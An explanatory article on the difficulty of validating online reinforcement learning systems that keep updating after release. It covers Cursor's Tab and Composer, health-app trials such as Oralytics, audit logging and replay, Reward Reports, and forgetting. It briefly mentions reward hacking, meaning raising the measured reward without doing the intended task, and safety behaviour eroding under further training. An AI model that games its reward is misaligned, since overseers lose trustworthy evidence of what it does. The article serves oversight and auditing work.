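# Why online reinforcement learning is hard to validate before deployment

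## What is online reinforcement learning, and what does validation normally check?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. The software takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers train and test most such systems before release, then ship a version that stays fixed. In online reinforcement learning, the system keeps changing after release, using scores from its interactions with the people and environments it serves.

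Validation means gathering evidence, before a system is used, that it will meet its requirements in use. This is difficult for a system that keeps learning, because the version tested is not the version people will be using a week later, or sometimes even later the same day. How much this matters depends on the details of the system.

### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor is a code editor made by Anysphere, and Tab is its completion model. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, according to the company post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson, and Kravtsov, 2025).

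A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it observes. For Tab, the observation is the state of the programmer's code, the action is a particular suggestion or none, and the policy is the model. The model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) determine how probable each action is. The reward is a number that scores an action. An update is a change to the weights, and a checkpoint is a version of the policy saved between two updates.

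Besides the policy, online reinforcement learning has a learning rule, which matters a good deal for testing. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the history as the running record of states, actions and rewards. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues for learning after release, defines a learning rule as a function from histories to policies. The learning rule uses everything that has happened so far to produce the next policy, and that policy selects an action for each situation. Both are at work in Tab, but only the policy is still at work once a developer freezes a model.

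Cursor's engineers wanted Tab to show a suggestion only when the user had a reasonable chance of accepting it. Suppose the bar is 25%. In the simplified version that Jain describes, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance costs 0.15. A policy that maximizes this reward will show the former and hold back the latter. The same trick works for any bar c: pay 1 − c for an acceptance and −c for a rejection. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

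Nobody writes the 25% rule into Tab's program. The judgement about when to make a suggestion is somewhere in the model's weights, and Jain acknowledges that Cursor leaves the details to the optimizer. An engineer could more easily inspect the older design of GitHub Copilot, a rival product, because it had a threshold they could find and read. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that Copilot ran a small separate model with 11 inputs and skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%.

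The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Assuming the same volume of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. These are the company's own figures, published without the underlying accept rates. They measure acceptance, which the reward is also based on, and not the quality of the accepted code.

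### Why the data has to be fresh

Tab is trained with a policy gradient method. The policy chooses actions with some randomness, and the engineers see which ones led to high or low rewards and adjust the weights to make the high-reward actions more likely. The randomness provides exploration, which means trying actions of uncertain value to learn from the results. Exploration is needed because users can accept or reject only the suggestions they are shown.

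The rule for the shift is the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

θ stands for the weights, s for the situation, a for the action, π(a | s, θ) for the probability that the policy gives to that action, R for the reward and J for the average reward. ∇ means the direction to move the weights for the steepest increase, and E means an average over many cases. For each action taken, the algorithm works out which change in the weights would have made that action more likely and multiplies the change by the reward the action earned. It then averages the results. Acceptances move the weights to make similar actions more likely, and rejections make them less likely.

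The formula's average must be taken over actions drawn from the same policy that the engineers are updating. Suppose that in one situation the policy shows a suggestion with probability q and otherwise shows nothing. The average reward is q(p − 0.25), so its slope as q rises is p − 0.25. The formula gives this slope because the suggestion appears in a share q of cases and each appearance is weighted by 1/q (the slope of log q), so the two factors cancel. They would not cancel if the actions came from a policy that showed the suggestion at a different rate.

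Suppose an update has raised q from 0.5 to 0.8, and the engineers reuse the old log. Suggestions appear in half of the old cases but are multiplied by 1/0.8, so the estimate is 0.625 of the true slope. This error affects only the size of the estimate. In a model that chooses among thousands of possible edits and uses the same weights for all of them, a different factor distorts each action's contribution, and the estimate can point in the wrong direction.

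On-policy data consists of interactions produced by the same version of the policy that is being updated. Each update makes the existing data stale, and Cursor collects new data by releasing the updated checkpoint to users. In September 2025, according to Jain, it took between 90 minutes and two hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update. Running around the clock at that pace would produce 12 to 16 checkpoints a day, and the service handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests during each cycle. This process makes it difficult to gather evidence before a release, because the data for each update does not exist until the previous checkpoint has served the public.

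Behdin and colleagues point out that the need for on-policy data comes from the chosen method, not the problem itself. Engineers can reuse old records by multiplying each by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. In the example, that ratio is 0.8/0.5, and it restores the correct slope. YouTube takes a similar approach. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it logs its recommendations with their probabilities, trains on those logs with an off-policy correction, and tries each new version on a small share of live traffic first. Meta trains the policy for its bidding system offline, from logged data, because mistakes in live auctions are costly. So a product can use reinforcement learning heavily and still change its policy only when its engineers choose. Tab's tight loop is one of several possible designs, and it is a demanding one to validate.

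### Three meanings of "online"

Researchers use "online" for at least three different arrangements, which causes confusion. The meaning that matters for validation is learning from live users after release, as Tab does.

Researchers who train language models often use "online" differently, to mean that the model samples fresh answers during training, before any release. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) classifies training by how often the copy of the model that generates answers receives new weights from the copy that learns from them. Training is online if this happens after every training step, semi-online if it happens every 5, 10 or 100 steps, and offline if it never happens. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a system that sends new weights to the generating copies immediately, without pausing them. This keeps their weights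 close to those of the learning copy and raised throughput by up to four times.

On-policy learning does not require live users. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, classes learning as on-policy when the updates are based mainly on output sampled from the current policy, wherever the feedback comes from. A developer can therefore train a model entirely on on-policy data and then freeze it on the day of release.

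The remaining usage covers systems that adapt through memory or context while the weights stay fixed. *CORAL* (2026) describes a language model that adjusts the settings of a recommender on a large video service. Every few days the model proposes a new configuration, the system applies it to the live service, and an A/B experiment (a comparison between randomly assigned groups of users) measures the effect. The system saves the result in a memory, which the model reads in the next cycle. The service's behaviour changes from cycle to cycle, but the changes are stored as text and settings that an engineer can read. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports that some people expect this approach to be enough, because a long enough context could make it unnecessary to update the weights from deployment.

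The boundary is blurry, and *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to cross it. The model played two text-based puzzle games and wrote notes on what it had learned. The notes raised its pass rate until they filled up the context and the gains levelled off. The researchers then trained the model to behave without the notes as it had behaved with them, which moved the knowledge into the weights, and had the updated model play again. This is a form of learning after release, but it uses no numerical reward, so strictly it falls just outside online reinforcement learning. The difference hardly matters to a tester, because the weights have changed either way.

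### How often the policy changes

In the fastest systems, a policy can change almost as quickly as feedback arrives. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes recommender systems in which the operator updates the deployed model while it is in use, and notes that on-policy methods are hard to run at such speeds. Lyft added a live learner to its ride-matching service in 2021. The learner updated its estimates of each match's value as match outcomes came in, and Behdin and colleagues call it the first documented case in ride-sharing.

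Language-model agents are now moving toward online learning too. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats every user reply as a training signal. A separate judging model reads the reply and scores the agent's previous action +1, −1 or 0, so an action gets a low score if the user has to repeat the request. If the reply contains a correction ("you should have checked the file first"), the judging model also turns it into a hint about what the agent should have written. Serving, judging and training run at the same time, but the serving copy receives new weights only at set points, so the policy doesn't change after every interaction. This is a research framework, and its personal-agent results come from simulated users, whose preferences the model took about ten sessions to match.

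Slower loops collect a batch of data before each update. *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* (2026), a statistical paper on health apps, calls this a tractable middle ground between offline learning and updating after every decision. Tab, with its cycle of up to two hours, works this way, as does Cursor's coding agent Composer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer got a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. MiWaves, a clinical trial of a phone app for people who use cannabis, made daily updates to its rules for sending prompts (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, 2026).

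*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of ADAPT, a trial of an app that encourages physical activity, due to start in autumn 2026. The system will decide twice a day from Monday to Saturday whether to send a participant a suggestion, but it will update its policy only once a week, on Monday night. The designers build in exploration by keeping the probability of sending a suggestion between 10% and 90%, so that the system keeps trying both options.

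The trial would update a separate policy for each of its 75 participants every week. It runs for 36 weeks, the first of which uses coin-flip decisions, so it would produce about 2,600 checkpoints (75 × 35), none of which exists when the trial starts.

### What ordinary validation checks

Most deployed models don't learn this way. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in *Transformer*, describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its current weights, which developers adjust in large chunks before deployment. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change those weights. Behdin and colleagues call the general pattern "train-then-fix" and trace it through AlphaGo to the backgammon programs of the 1990s.

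Validation was developed for that pattern. The developers set aside part of their data as a test set and never train on it, because a model can score well on examples it has memorized. They train the model on the rest, freeze its weights, give that version an identifier, and run it on the test set. If it gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right, the estimate of its true accuracy is 90%, give or take about two percentage points. That estimate applies to that version and to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. If the developers change the weights, they issue a new identifier and run the tests again.

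Applying the test result to the product assumes that the version stays the same, that the data can be inspected, and that people use the product in ways that resemble the test.

People rarely state the assumption about the version because it automatically holds for a frozen model. Gabe Goodhart of IBM described the intuition in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." That isn't guaranteed for Tab, because a checkpoint scored at nine in the morning may be several updates old by the end of the working day. Testers can run the tests again, as Dong and colleagues did when they scored their model through successive rounds on the same kind of held-out set, 128 game maps. But the new score describes another snapshot, and testers can't get it until that snapshot exists.

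Developers can inspect a fixed training set before anyone uses the product. They can look for wrong labels, private information, missing groups of people, and test questions that have leaked into the training data. They may do this badly, and often do with very large datasets, but all the data is available to examine. A model that learns online will also train on what users do after deployment, so developers cannot inspect that data in advance.

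Frozen models can also run into trouble after testing, because the world drifts away from any test set. Drift matters less in some settings. In work published in 2022, a frozen policy trained entirely in simulation beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Gazi and colleagues attribute this partly to a very faithful simulator and to the fact that the core of the task changes little from one race to the next. By contrast, Jackson and colleagues found that the user was the hardest part of Composer's working environment to simulate. Testers can at least hold a frozen model fixed while they assess how far the world has changed. When a model keeps learning during use, its policy changes too, partly in response to users who are themselves responding to it.

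## What is there to audit when the system produces its own training data?

An audit examines a system and its records to establish what the system did and why. To audit a frozen model, an outside auditor would ask the developer for the training data, the training code, the weights and the test report. All of these exist on the day of release, and if the developer keeps copies, an auditor can examine the same ones a year later.

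An online learner also has training code on the day of release, and this code is more useful to an auditor than usual because it contains the learning rule that will produce every later policy. But the weights and the test report cover only the first of a series of checkpoints, and most of the training data does not exist yet. That data will depend on the policies in use when it is collected. For example, a more cautious version of Cursor's Tab in March would produce different data for the April updates.

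By the time an auditor asks for the data, some of it may be gone. Companies delete logs to save storage or protect privacy, sometimes at a user's request. Deleting a record doesn't undo its effect on the weights, so a policy can reflect data that nobody can still inspect. Other records never reach permanent storage. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, point out that phones and wearables may not have room to store every intermediate result. If designers keep only a summary, nobody can perfectly reconstruct what the algorithm did.

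Earlier guidelines for clinical trials of AI asked researchers to state the algorithm's version, which is enough to identify a frozen model. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) argues that a team running an online algorithm has to index and save every policy update, the data that went into it, and any change to the code.

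### The Oralytics trial

One example is Oralytics, a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. The researchers recruited participants from UCLA dental clinics and gave each an electric toothbrush with built-in sensors. An hour before each participant's usual morning and evening brushing times, an algorithm determined whether the app would send a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or a chance to win a gift.

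The system made 140 decisions for each participant over 70 days. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) gives the original plan as about 70 users. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79 people enrolled, which makes about 11,000 decisions in total. Every Sunday morning, the system updated its policy using all the data so far from all participants, then used the new policy for everyone. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, so there were a little over 40 checkpoints.

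The model is tiny by current standards. It takes in the time of day, the participant's recent brushing quality, the number of recent prompts, and whether the participant opened the app the day before. A linear formula with 15 coefficients turns these into an estimate of the reward with and without a prompt. The algorithm doesn't settle on a single value for each coefficient. It keeps a probability distribution over possible values and narrows it as data comes in. The chance of sending a prompt is

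π = E[ ρ(f(s) · β) ]

where f(s) stands for the facts about the participant, β for the coefficients that determine the benefit of a prompt, and E for an average over the likely values of β. The function ρ is an S-shaped curve that turns a larger estimated benefit into a higher probability. Its ends stay away from 0 and 1, so the app always has some chance of sending a prompt and some chance of staying quiet.

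The reward is R = Q − C, where Q is brushing quality and C is a penalty for prompting someone who has had many prompts recently. C also depends on how well the person has been brushing.

### Replaying a decision

Suppose a participant complains about a prompt that arrived at 7 a.m. on a Tuesday. To explain it, an auditor would try to rerun the decision and see if the software produces the same prompt.

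The auditor first needs the checkpoint that was in use at the time, which may not be the latest one. Oralytics created a new schedule of prompts every morning, but the app fetched it only when the participant opened the app. Until then, the app kept using the old schedule. A prompt on Tuesday could therefore come from a policy that Sunday's update had already replaced.

The auditor also needs the input exactly as the algorithm received it. Ghosh and colleagues describe a deployment of HeartSteps, an app that suggests physical activity, in which step counts sometimes arrived too late for a decision and the algorithm used estimates instead. Nobody logged the estimates, and the real counts overwrote them on arrival. This made the dataset a more accurate record of people's walking, but researchers could not reconstruct some of the algorithm's decisions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend storing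 both values, and recording the time on the device because a server's clock shows only when the data arrived.

With the checkpoint and the input, an auditor can in principle recompute the probability of sending a prompt. Trella and colleagues saved it anyway, because a code change during the trial could make the calculation hard to repeat. The probability helps an auditor distinguish an unlucky draw from a bug, and analysts need it to estimate how a different policy would have performed. If the probability was 0.7, the software in effect drew a random number between 0 and 1 and sent the prompt if the number was below 0.7. The auditor can repeat the draw with the random seed, the starting value for the random number generator, but without it can confirm only that a prompt was likely.

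That explains the prompt in terms of the policy. To explain the policy, an auditor has to replay the updates that produced it, which requires the rewards and the code that computed them. If Cursor's engineers raised Tab's threshold for showing a suggestion from 25% to 30%, for example, an accepted suggestion would earn 0.70 instead of 0.75, but the log of acceptances wouldn't show the change. The Oralytics team also kept the raw sensor data behind each reward, because the trial's main analysis examined brushing quality without the penalty for prompts.

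An auditor must know which records each update used, and often their order. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new data point. It ends at 0.25 if the data points are 1 then 0, but at 0.5 if the order is reversed. Neural networks usually learn in small steps like this, so the order of their data matters too. Oralytics recomputed its coefficients from the whole history each week, so order made no difference. But an auditor still couldn't tell from dates alone which records went into an update, because the system set aside late or malformed data.

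Finally, the record must show which software version was running at every moment. During the pilot study of MiWaves, the cannabis app, developers found a bug that made the algorithm get the time of day wrong. They fixed it while the study was running and gave the corrected program a new version number, so analysts can tell which code produced each decision.

Ghosh and colleagues advise teams to test all this before launch by checking that the logged inputs reproduce the logged outputs. For both Oralytics and MiWaves, researchers rebuilt the model's parameters after each update and matched them against the deployment logs. This is good evidence that replay can work, but the conditions were favourable. The models were small, updates were infrequent, and most of the computation ran on servers that the researchers controlled. Even so, an engineering fault caused the data of 7 of the 79 Oralytics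 participants to be saved incorrectly, and the researchers had to exclude them from their analysis. In a system with a shared policy, such a fault can affect everyone, because each person's data helps determine the prompts that others receive.

A complete log may not be enough to replay a large neural network's training exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits would compute 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it at 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round to 101. Real machines keep many more digits, but parallel hardware splits a sum across many processors, and the partial results may arrive in a different order on each run. The differences enter the weights, and each later update builds on them. Engineers can often force a fixed order,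 but this usually slows training.

An auditor can limit the problem by replaying each update separately from the checkpoint saved just before it, and accepting a match within some tolerance, instead of replaying every update in sequence since release. But then the company has to keep every checkpoint. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of updates every five hours would fill about 350 terabytes. Exact replay would also require the optimizer's state, such as its running averages of past gradients, which can take up more space than the weights.

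Some causes of failure are outside the developer's control. Ghosh and colleagues note that the maker of a fitness tracker may change how it counts steps without telling anyone. The same walk would then produce a different input, and the developer's version history would not record the change.

### Repeating the trial

A successful replay establishes that the logs and the software agree. A health agency thinking of recommending the app would also want to know if a second trial, with new participants, would reach the same conclusion. Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024), in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, found that with some common learning algorithms it might not, however many people take part. (Bandit algorithms are simple reinforcement learning algorithms that don't model how an action affects later situations.)

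In the paper's simplest example, an app makes two decisions for each participant. A prompt has no effect on the reward the first time and lowers it by 0.25 the second time, as it might if people grew tired of prompts. At the first decision, the algorithm flips a coin for each participant to decide whether to send a prompt. It then compares the average reward with and without a prompt, and at the second decision it mostly picks the option with the higher average.

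Since the prompt had no effect the first time, chance determines which option comes out ahead. Suppose the algorithm then follows the apparent winner 95% of the time. In about half the trials, it will prompt 95% of participants at the second decision, and the average reward per decision will be −0.25 × 0.95 / 2, or about −0.119. In the other half, it will prompt only 5% of them, and the average will be about −0.006. A larger trial shrinks the gap between the two options at the first decision, but one will still be slightly ahead, and the algorithm's choice depends only on which one. Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 trials with 100,000 participants each, and the results still didn't settle on one value.

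In another constructed example, both the algorithm and the later analysis assumed that a curved relationship was a straight line. The estimated treatment effect was positive in some repetitions and negative in others, and increasing the number of participants to a million barely helped. A research team would see only its own trial, so it could not tell that another repetition might reverse the result.

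Zhang and colleagues call an algorithm replicable if two independent repetitions of a trial become ever more likely to produce nearly the same policy as the trial grows. Formally, at each decision time and for any tolerance ε,

P( max |π(a | s; H) − π(a | s; H′)| > ε ) → 0 as n → ∞

where H and H′ are the histories from the two repetitions, n is the number of participants in each, and the maximum covers every situation s and action a. The condition must hold even for the least favourable of the populations under consideration.

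Oralytics used its S-shaped curve for this reason. Ordinary Thompson sampling, the method it adapts, bases the probability of sending a prompt only on whether the prompt's benefit is above or below zero, so when there is little or no benefit, noise can push the probability far in either direction. With the smooth curve, an estimate close to zero gives a similar, middling probability in both repetitions. But the guarantee applies to very large trials, and Oralytics had 79 participants. It also assumes that everyone joins at once, whereas Oralytics recruited about five people every two weeks. Zhang and colleagues expect their ideas to extend to gradual recruitment, but they haven't proved it.

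The logs are also harder to analyse because the participants shared a policy, so each person's prompts depended on everyone else's earlier data. The usual formulas for a margin of error assume independent participants, so they generally don't apply, as Gazi and colleagues explain in their survey. Valid methods exist for some algorithms with smooth policies, and they give wider margins than those for independent participants. Even with every record from the trial, an auditor who used the usual formulas could be too confident in the results.

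### Reward Reports

Logs of this kind don't contain the designers' reasons for choosing a reward, or what they expected it to do. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a document that would record both. It was meant to let outside auditors and regulators see what a system is optimizing for and judge whether that is appropriate.

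*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sets out the format. A Reward Report begins with basic details such as who runs the system and when a given reward was in use. Designers then state the system's goal, the measures they chose for the reward, the measures they left out but still monitor, and any known cases of reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure). Further sections cover the people the system affects and how they can contest its decisions, the technical implementation, and the tests. The last section is a maintenance plan, which lists when the designers will revisit the report, which events would prompt an earlier review, and what they have changed so far.

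The format builds on model cards, which describe a trained model's intended uses and test results, and datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from and what it contains. Gilbert and colleagues regard the changelog as the main difference. They argue that new model cards for each version wouldn't explain why the designers chose a particular learning algorithm, what they expected from it, or what evidence would change their minds. Outside users may also access the model through an interface that stays the same when the model changes.

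Gilbert and colleagues worked with Meta's designers on a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta launched in August 2022. Users could flag replies as biased or inappropriate, and Meta planned to use this feedback in later updates. The report raises questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation. Gilbert and colleagues also wrote reports for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. Because these examples come from the people who proposed the format, they are better evidence that designers can answer the questions than that the answers help an auditor.

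A Reward Report is a sensible place to record changes to the reward, the learning rule or the data pipeline. Checkpoints are better left to an automatic log, because at Tab's pace designers would have to write a dozen or more entries a day. Logs are also needed to replay the Tuesday prompt, which nobody could do from a Reward Report.

### Counting the versions

A system that updates every five hours produces 1,752 checkpoints a year. An outside evaluation can take weeks. The figures in the table hold if an evaluation takes three weeks and Composer and Tab keep up their fastest reported pace all year.

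| System | Time between updates | Checkpoints a year | Updates during a three-week evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | 1 week | 52 | 3 |
| MiWaves | 1 day | 365 | 21 |
| Composer | 5 hours | 1,752 | about 100 |
| Tab | 90 minutes to 2 hours | 4,380 to 5,840 | 252 to 336 |

By the time evaluators reported on a Composer checkpoint, about 100 newer ones would have followed it. Evaluators working without a break would cover 17 checkpoints in a year, or about 1% of the total. Hiring more evaluators would raise the percentage, but each report would still cover a checkpoint that was three weeks old.

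Auditors can therefore confirm that the version of a frozen model people are using passed a given set of tests. With an online learner, they can confirm as much about an old checkpoint, which is useful for settling a complaint or investigating an accident. For the system as it runs today, they can mostly vouch for the process. They can confirm that the learning rule is the one the company describes, that a sample of past decisions and updates replays correctly, and that each new checkpoint went through its release check, the tests it must pass before it serves users.

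The National Institutes of Health requires the clinical trials it funds to register their design in advance, and Trella and colleagues treat the online algorithm as part of that design. The Oralytics team couldn't register the later policies because the participants hadn't yet generated the data for them, so it registered the algorithm that would produce them and designed it to run without manual changes. These steps let other scientists know what the researchers did, but an algorithm can run exactly as registered and still learn a bad policy. In their paper on fidelity, Trella and colleagues conclude that researchers can validate an online algorithm only once the trial is over.

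## Why does testing the starting model say little about later versions?

When developers release an online learner, they release a learning rule along with a starting policy. To validate the system, they would need evidence about the policies the rule might later produce.

Behdin and colleagues write the learning rule as

σ: H → Δ(Π)

H is the set of possible histories, and Π is the set of policies the system can represent. Δ(Π) means the output is a probability distribution over policies, because training often involves chance and can produce different weights from the same data. The starting policy is π₀, and every later policy depends on a history that hasn't happened yet.

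Suppose the system must fail at no more than 1% of its tasks, and let F(π) be the failure rate of policy π. For a frozen model, testers need evidence that F(π₀) ≤ 1%. For an online learner, they need evidence that

P( F(π_k) ≤ 1% for every k from 0 to K ) ≥ 1 − δ

where π_k is the policy after k updates, K is the number of updates the evidence has to cover, and δ is the risk of failure that the developer will accept. The probability ranges over all the histories that could plausibly occur. A test of the starting model deals only with k = 0.

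A system that chooses between two actions and observes success or failure has four possible results at each step, so there are over a million possible histories after ten steps (4¹⁰). Many of these histories lead to similar policies, and some properties hold for all of them. For example, an engineer can confirm from the code that Oralytics kept the probability of a prompt within limits whatever the data, but not that the prompts would improve anyone's brushing.

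Outside a simulator, testers can't try the histories one by one either. Behdin and colleagues use a formal model in which a system can never return to an earlier history. If a week of live learning goes badly, engineers can restore the old checkpoint, but they can't undo what users experienced that week.

### Two runs of the same program

Suppose an app can send message A, which works 50% of the time, or message B, which works 60% of the time. The learner tries each message once, then always sends whichever has the higher success rate so far.

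If A works on its first try and B fails, A's average is 100% and B's is 0%. A's average will fall as the learner keeps sending it, but it can't reach zero because A has worked once. B's average stays at zero because the learner never tries B again, so the learner sends A, the worse message, forever. The chance of this start is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The total chance of getting stuck on A is higher because other starts can end the same way. For example, if both messages fail at first, the learner will stick with whichever one works first.

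All these runs use the same code and start from the same policy, so a test before release would give the same result for a run that later settles on A as for one that settles on B.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a similar example, in which the learner gets stuck with probability 1/4. It traces the failure to partial feedback, meaning that the learner sees the result of the option it chose but not what the other would have produced. Trying each option more often at the start helps, but even after 200 tries of each message, A would still be ahead in about 2% of runs. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes proofs that learners of this kind can fail with substantial probability even when they start with many samples.

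Engineers know about this problem and usually address it with exploration. Oralytics and ADAPT both keep trying each option, so neither would abandon a message after one failure. Learners without deliberate exploration can also do well in some settings. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) found that they beat more careful algorithms when there are many options and little time, because discarding poor options forces the learner to try others. The 20% failure rate is therefore specific to this example.

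Exploration doesn't make the starting test more informative. The algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' simulations explored, and repeated trials still ended with very different policies. Slower learning can reduce the risk of settling on a worse policy, but the system then takes longer to learn anything useful. *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* proves that another simple learning rule sometimes settles on the worse of two options, and that with a constant step size, the chance of this falls towards zero as the steps get smaller.

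### How a test result weakens

A release test is clearly a poor guide to later versions of a message app that starts with no knowledge. But many products are already good at release and change only slightly with each update, so a developer might expect the release test to stay valid for a while, and it is possible to work out how long.

Suppose testers run the starting version through 3,000 episodes, each a complete task such as a customer-service conversation, and see no failures. If the failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, a bound we call p₀.

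Now the system starts to update. Total variation distance measures how much probability an update moves from some actions to others:

½ Σ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

where π and π′ are the policies before and after the update, and the sum covers every action a in situation s. If a policy used to show a suggestion 50% of the time in some situation and now shows it 51% of the time, the distance is 0.01. Suppose that no update moves the probabilities in any situation by more than ε.

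Imagine running the old and new policies side by side on the same task, matching their random draws as closely as possible. While they remain in the same situation, they choose different actions with probability at most ε at each step. Over an episode of H steps, the chance that they ever part ways is at most Hε. If they never do, the episode ends the same way for both. One update can therefore raise the failure rate by at most Hε. After k updates, the probabilities in any situation have moved by at most kε in total, so

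p_k ≤ p₀ + kHε

This assumes that the environment hasn't changed, which is generous when the system can change its own users' behaviour.

With 20 steps per episode and ε = 0.0001, each update adds 0.2 percentage points to the bound. A week of five-hour updates contains about 34 of them, so by the end of the week the bound is

0.001 + 34 × 20 × 0.0001 = 0.069

or 6.9%, up from 0.1%. After about 15 weeks it passes 100% and says nothing.

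This worst case assumes that every update pushes the model in the same direction and that every changed action turns a success into a failure. In practice some changes cancel out, and updates are meant to improve the system. The version running at the end of the week may be fine, or even better than the tested version, but the old test no longer shows that. Another 3,000 episodes without a failure would bring the bound on the failure rate back to 0.1%, but only for the checkpoint that ran them.

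A developer could make the original result hold for longer by making smaller updates. But to keep the bound at 1% for a week, ε would have to be about 0.000013. The whole week's learning could then change fewer than one choice in 2,000 in any situation, so there would be little point in updating the system.

Real updates can be far larger than this. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that a single update changed the preferred action in an average of about 9% of situations for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, two programs that learn to play Atari games. More than 50 practitioners surveyed for the paper had estimated how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of situations, and their median answer was 1,000.

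The programs always take the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change in the estimates can switch their choice. Any switch moves all the probability in that situation, which makes ε 1 and the bound useless after one update. Yet the programs still played well. Late in training, about 5% of their preferred actions switched at every update even though their scores had stopped changing, so the bound can be very pessimistic. Policy gradient methods like Tab's adjust the probabilities directly and may change less abruptly.

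Retesting only the situations that appear in the new data can miss changes in the model's behavior. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains that an update also changes a network's output in other situations, because the network uses the same weights for every situation.

### Forgetting old skills

Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when those unintended changes damage something the system used to do well. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes experiments in which language models lost domain knowledge, reasoning ability and reading comprehension as developers trained them on further instructions. The losses were greater in larger models, across sizes from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. In other experiments, training on a sequence of new tasks also weakened the models' safety behaviour and ability to follow instructions.

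Safety behaviour is a particular concern because release tests may cover it thoroughly, but ordinary use rarely requires it. A coding assistant might go weeks without a request for malware, so its updates would contain few examples of refusing one. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that even harmless fine-tuning can degrade safety, and that adding safety examples to the training data doesn't reliably prevent this.

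Some of the measured forgetting is what the survey calls "spurious forgetting", in which a model keeps the underlying knowledge but stops applying it to the task. Further training can recover the skill, and freezing the lower layers of the network largely prevents the loss. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge, although the user still gets a worse answer.

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting while doing at least comparably on the new task. The paper attributes this to on-policy data, which the model generates itself during training. *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same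 advantage across dozens of training runs, and found that models forgot more when their output probabilities moved further from those of the starting model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) confirmed the advantage in one model with 3 billion parameters, although reinforcement learning was slower to learn the new task. It also concluded that the shift in outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting.

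This is encouraging for systems like Tab and Composer, and it suggests developers should monitor how far each checkpoint has moved from the one they tested. But these experiments measured the downsides of adapting a model to a new task, so they don't show what happens after thousands of updates from live users.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning from new data, even if its old skills are intact. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, which is different from forgetting.

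In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk using PPO, a standard policy gradient method that developers also use on language models. In one experiment, the environment, including the floor's friction, stayed the same throughout. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, it failed every episode. These results are averages over 30 runs, so the collapse wasn't due to one unlucky run. A tester who examined the robot at 3 million steps would have seen it at its best.

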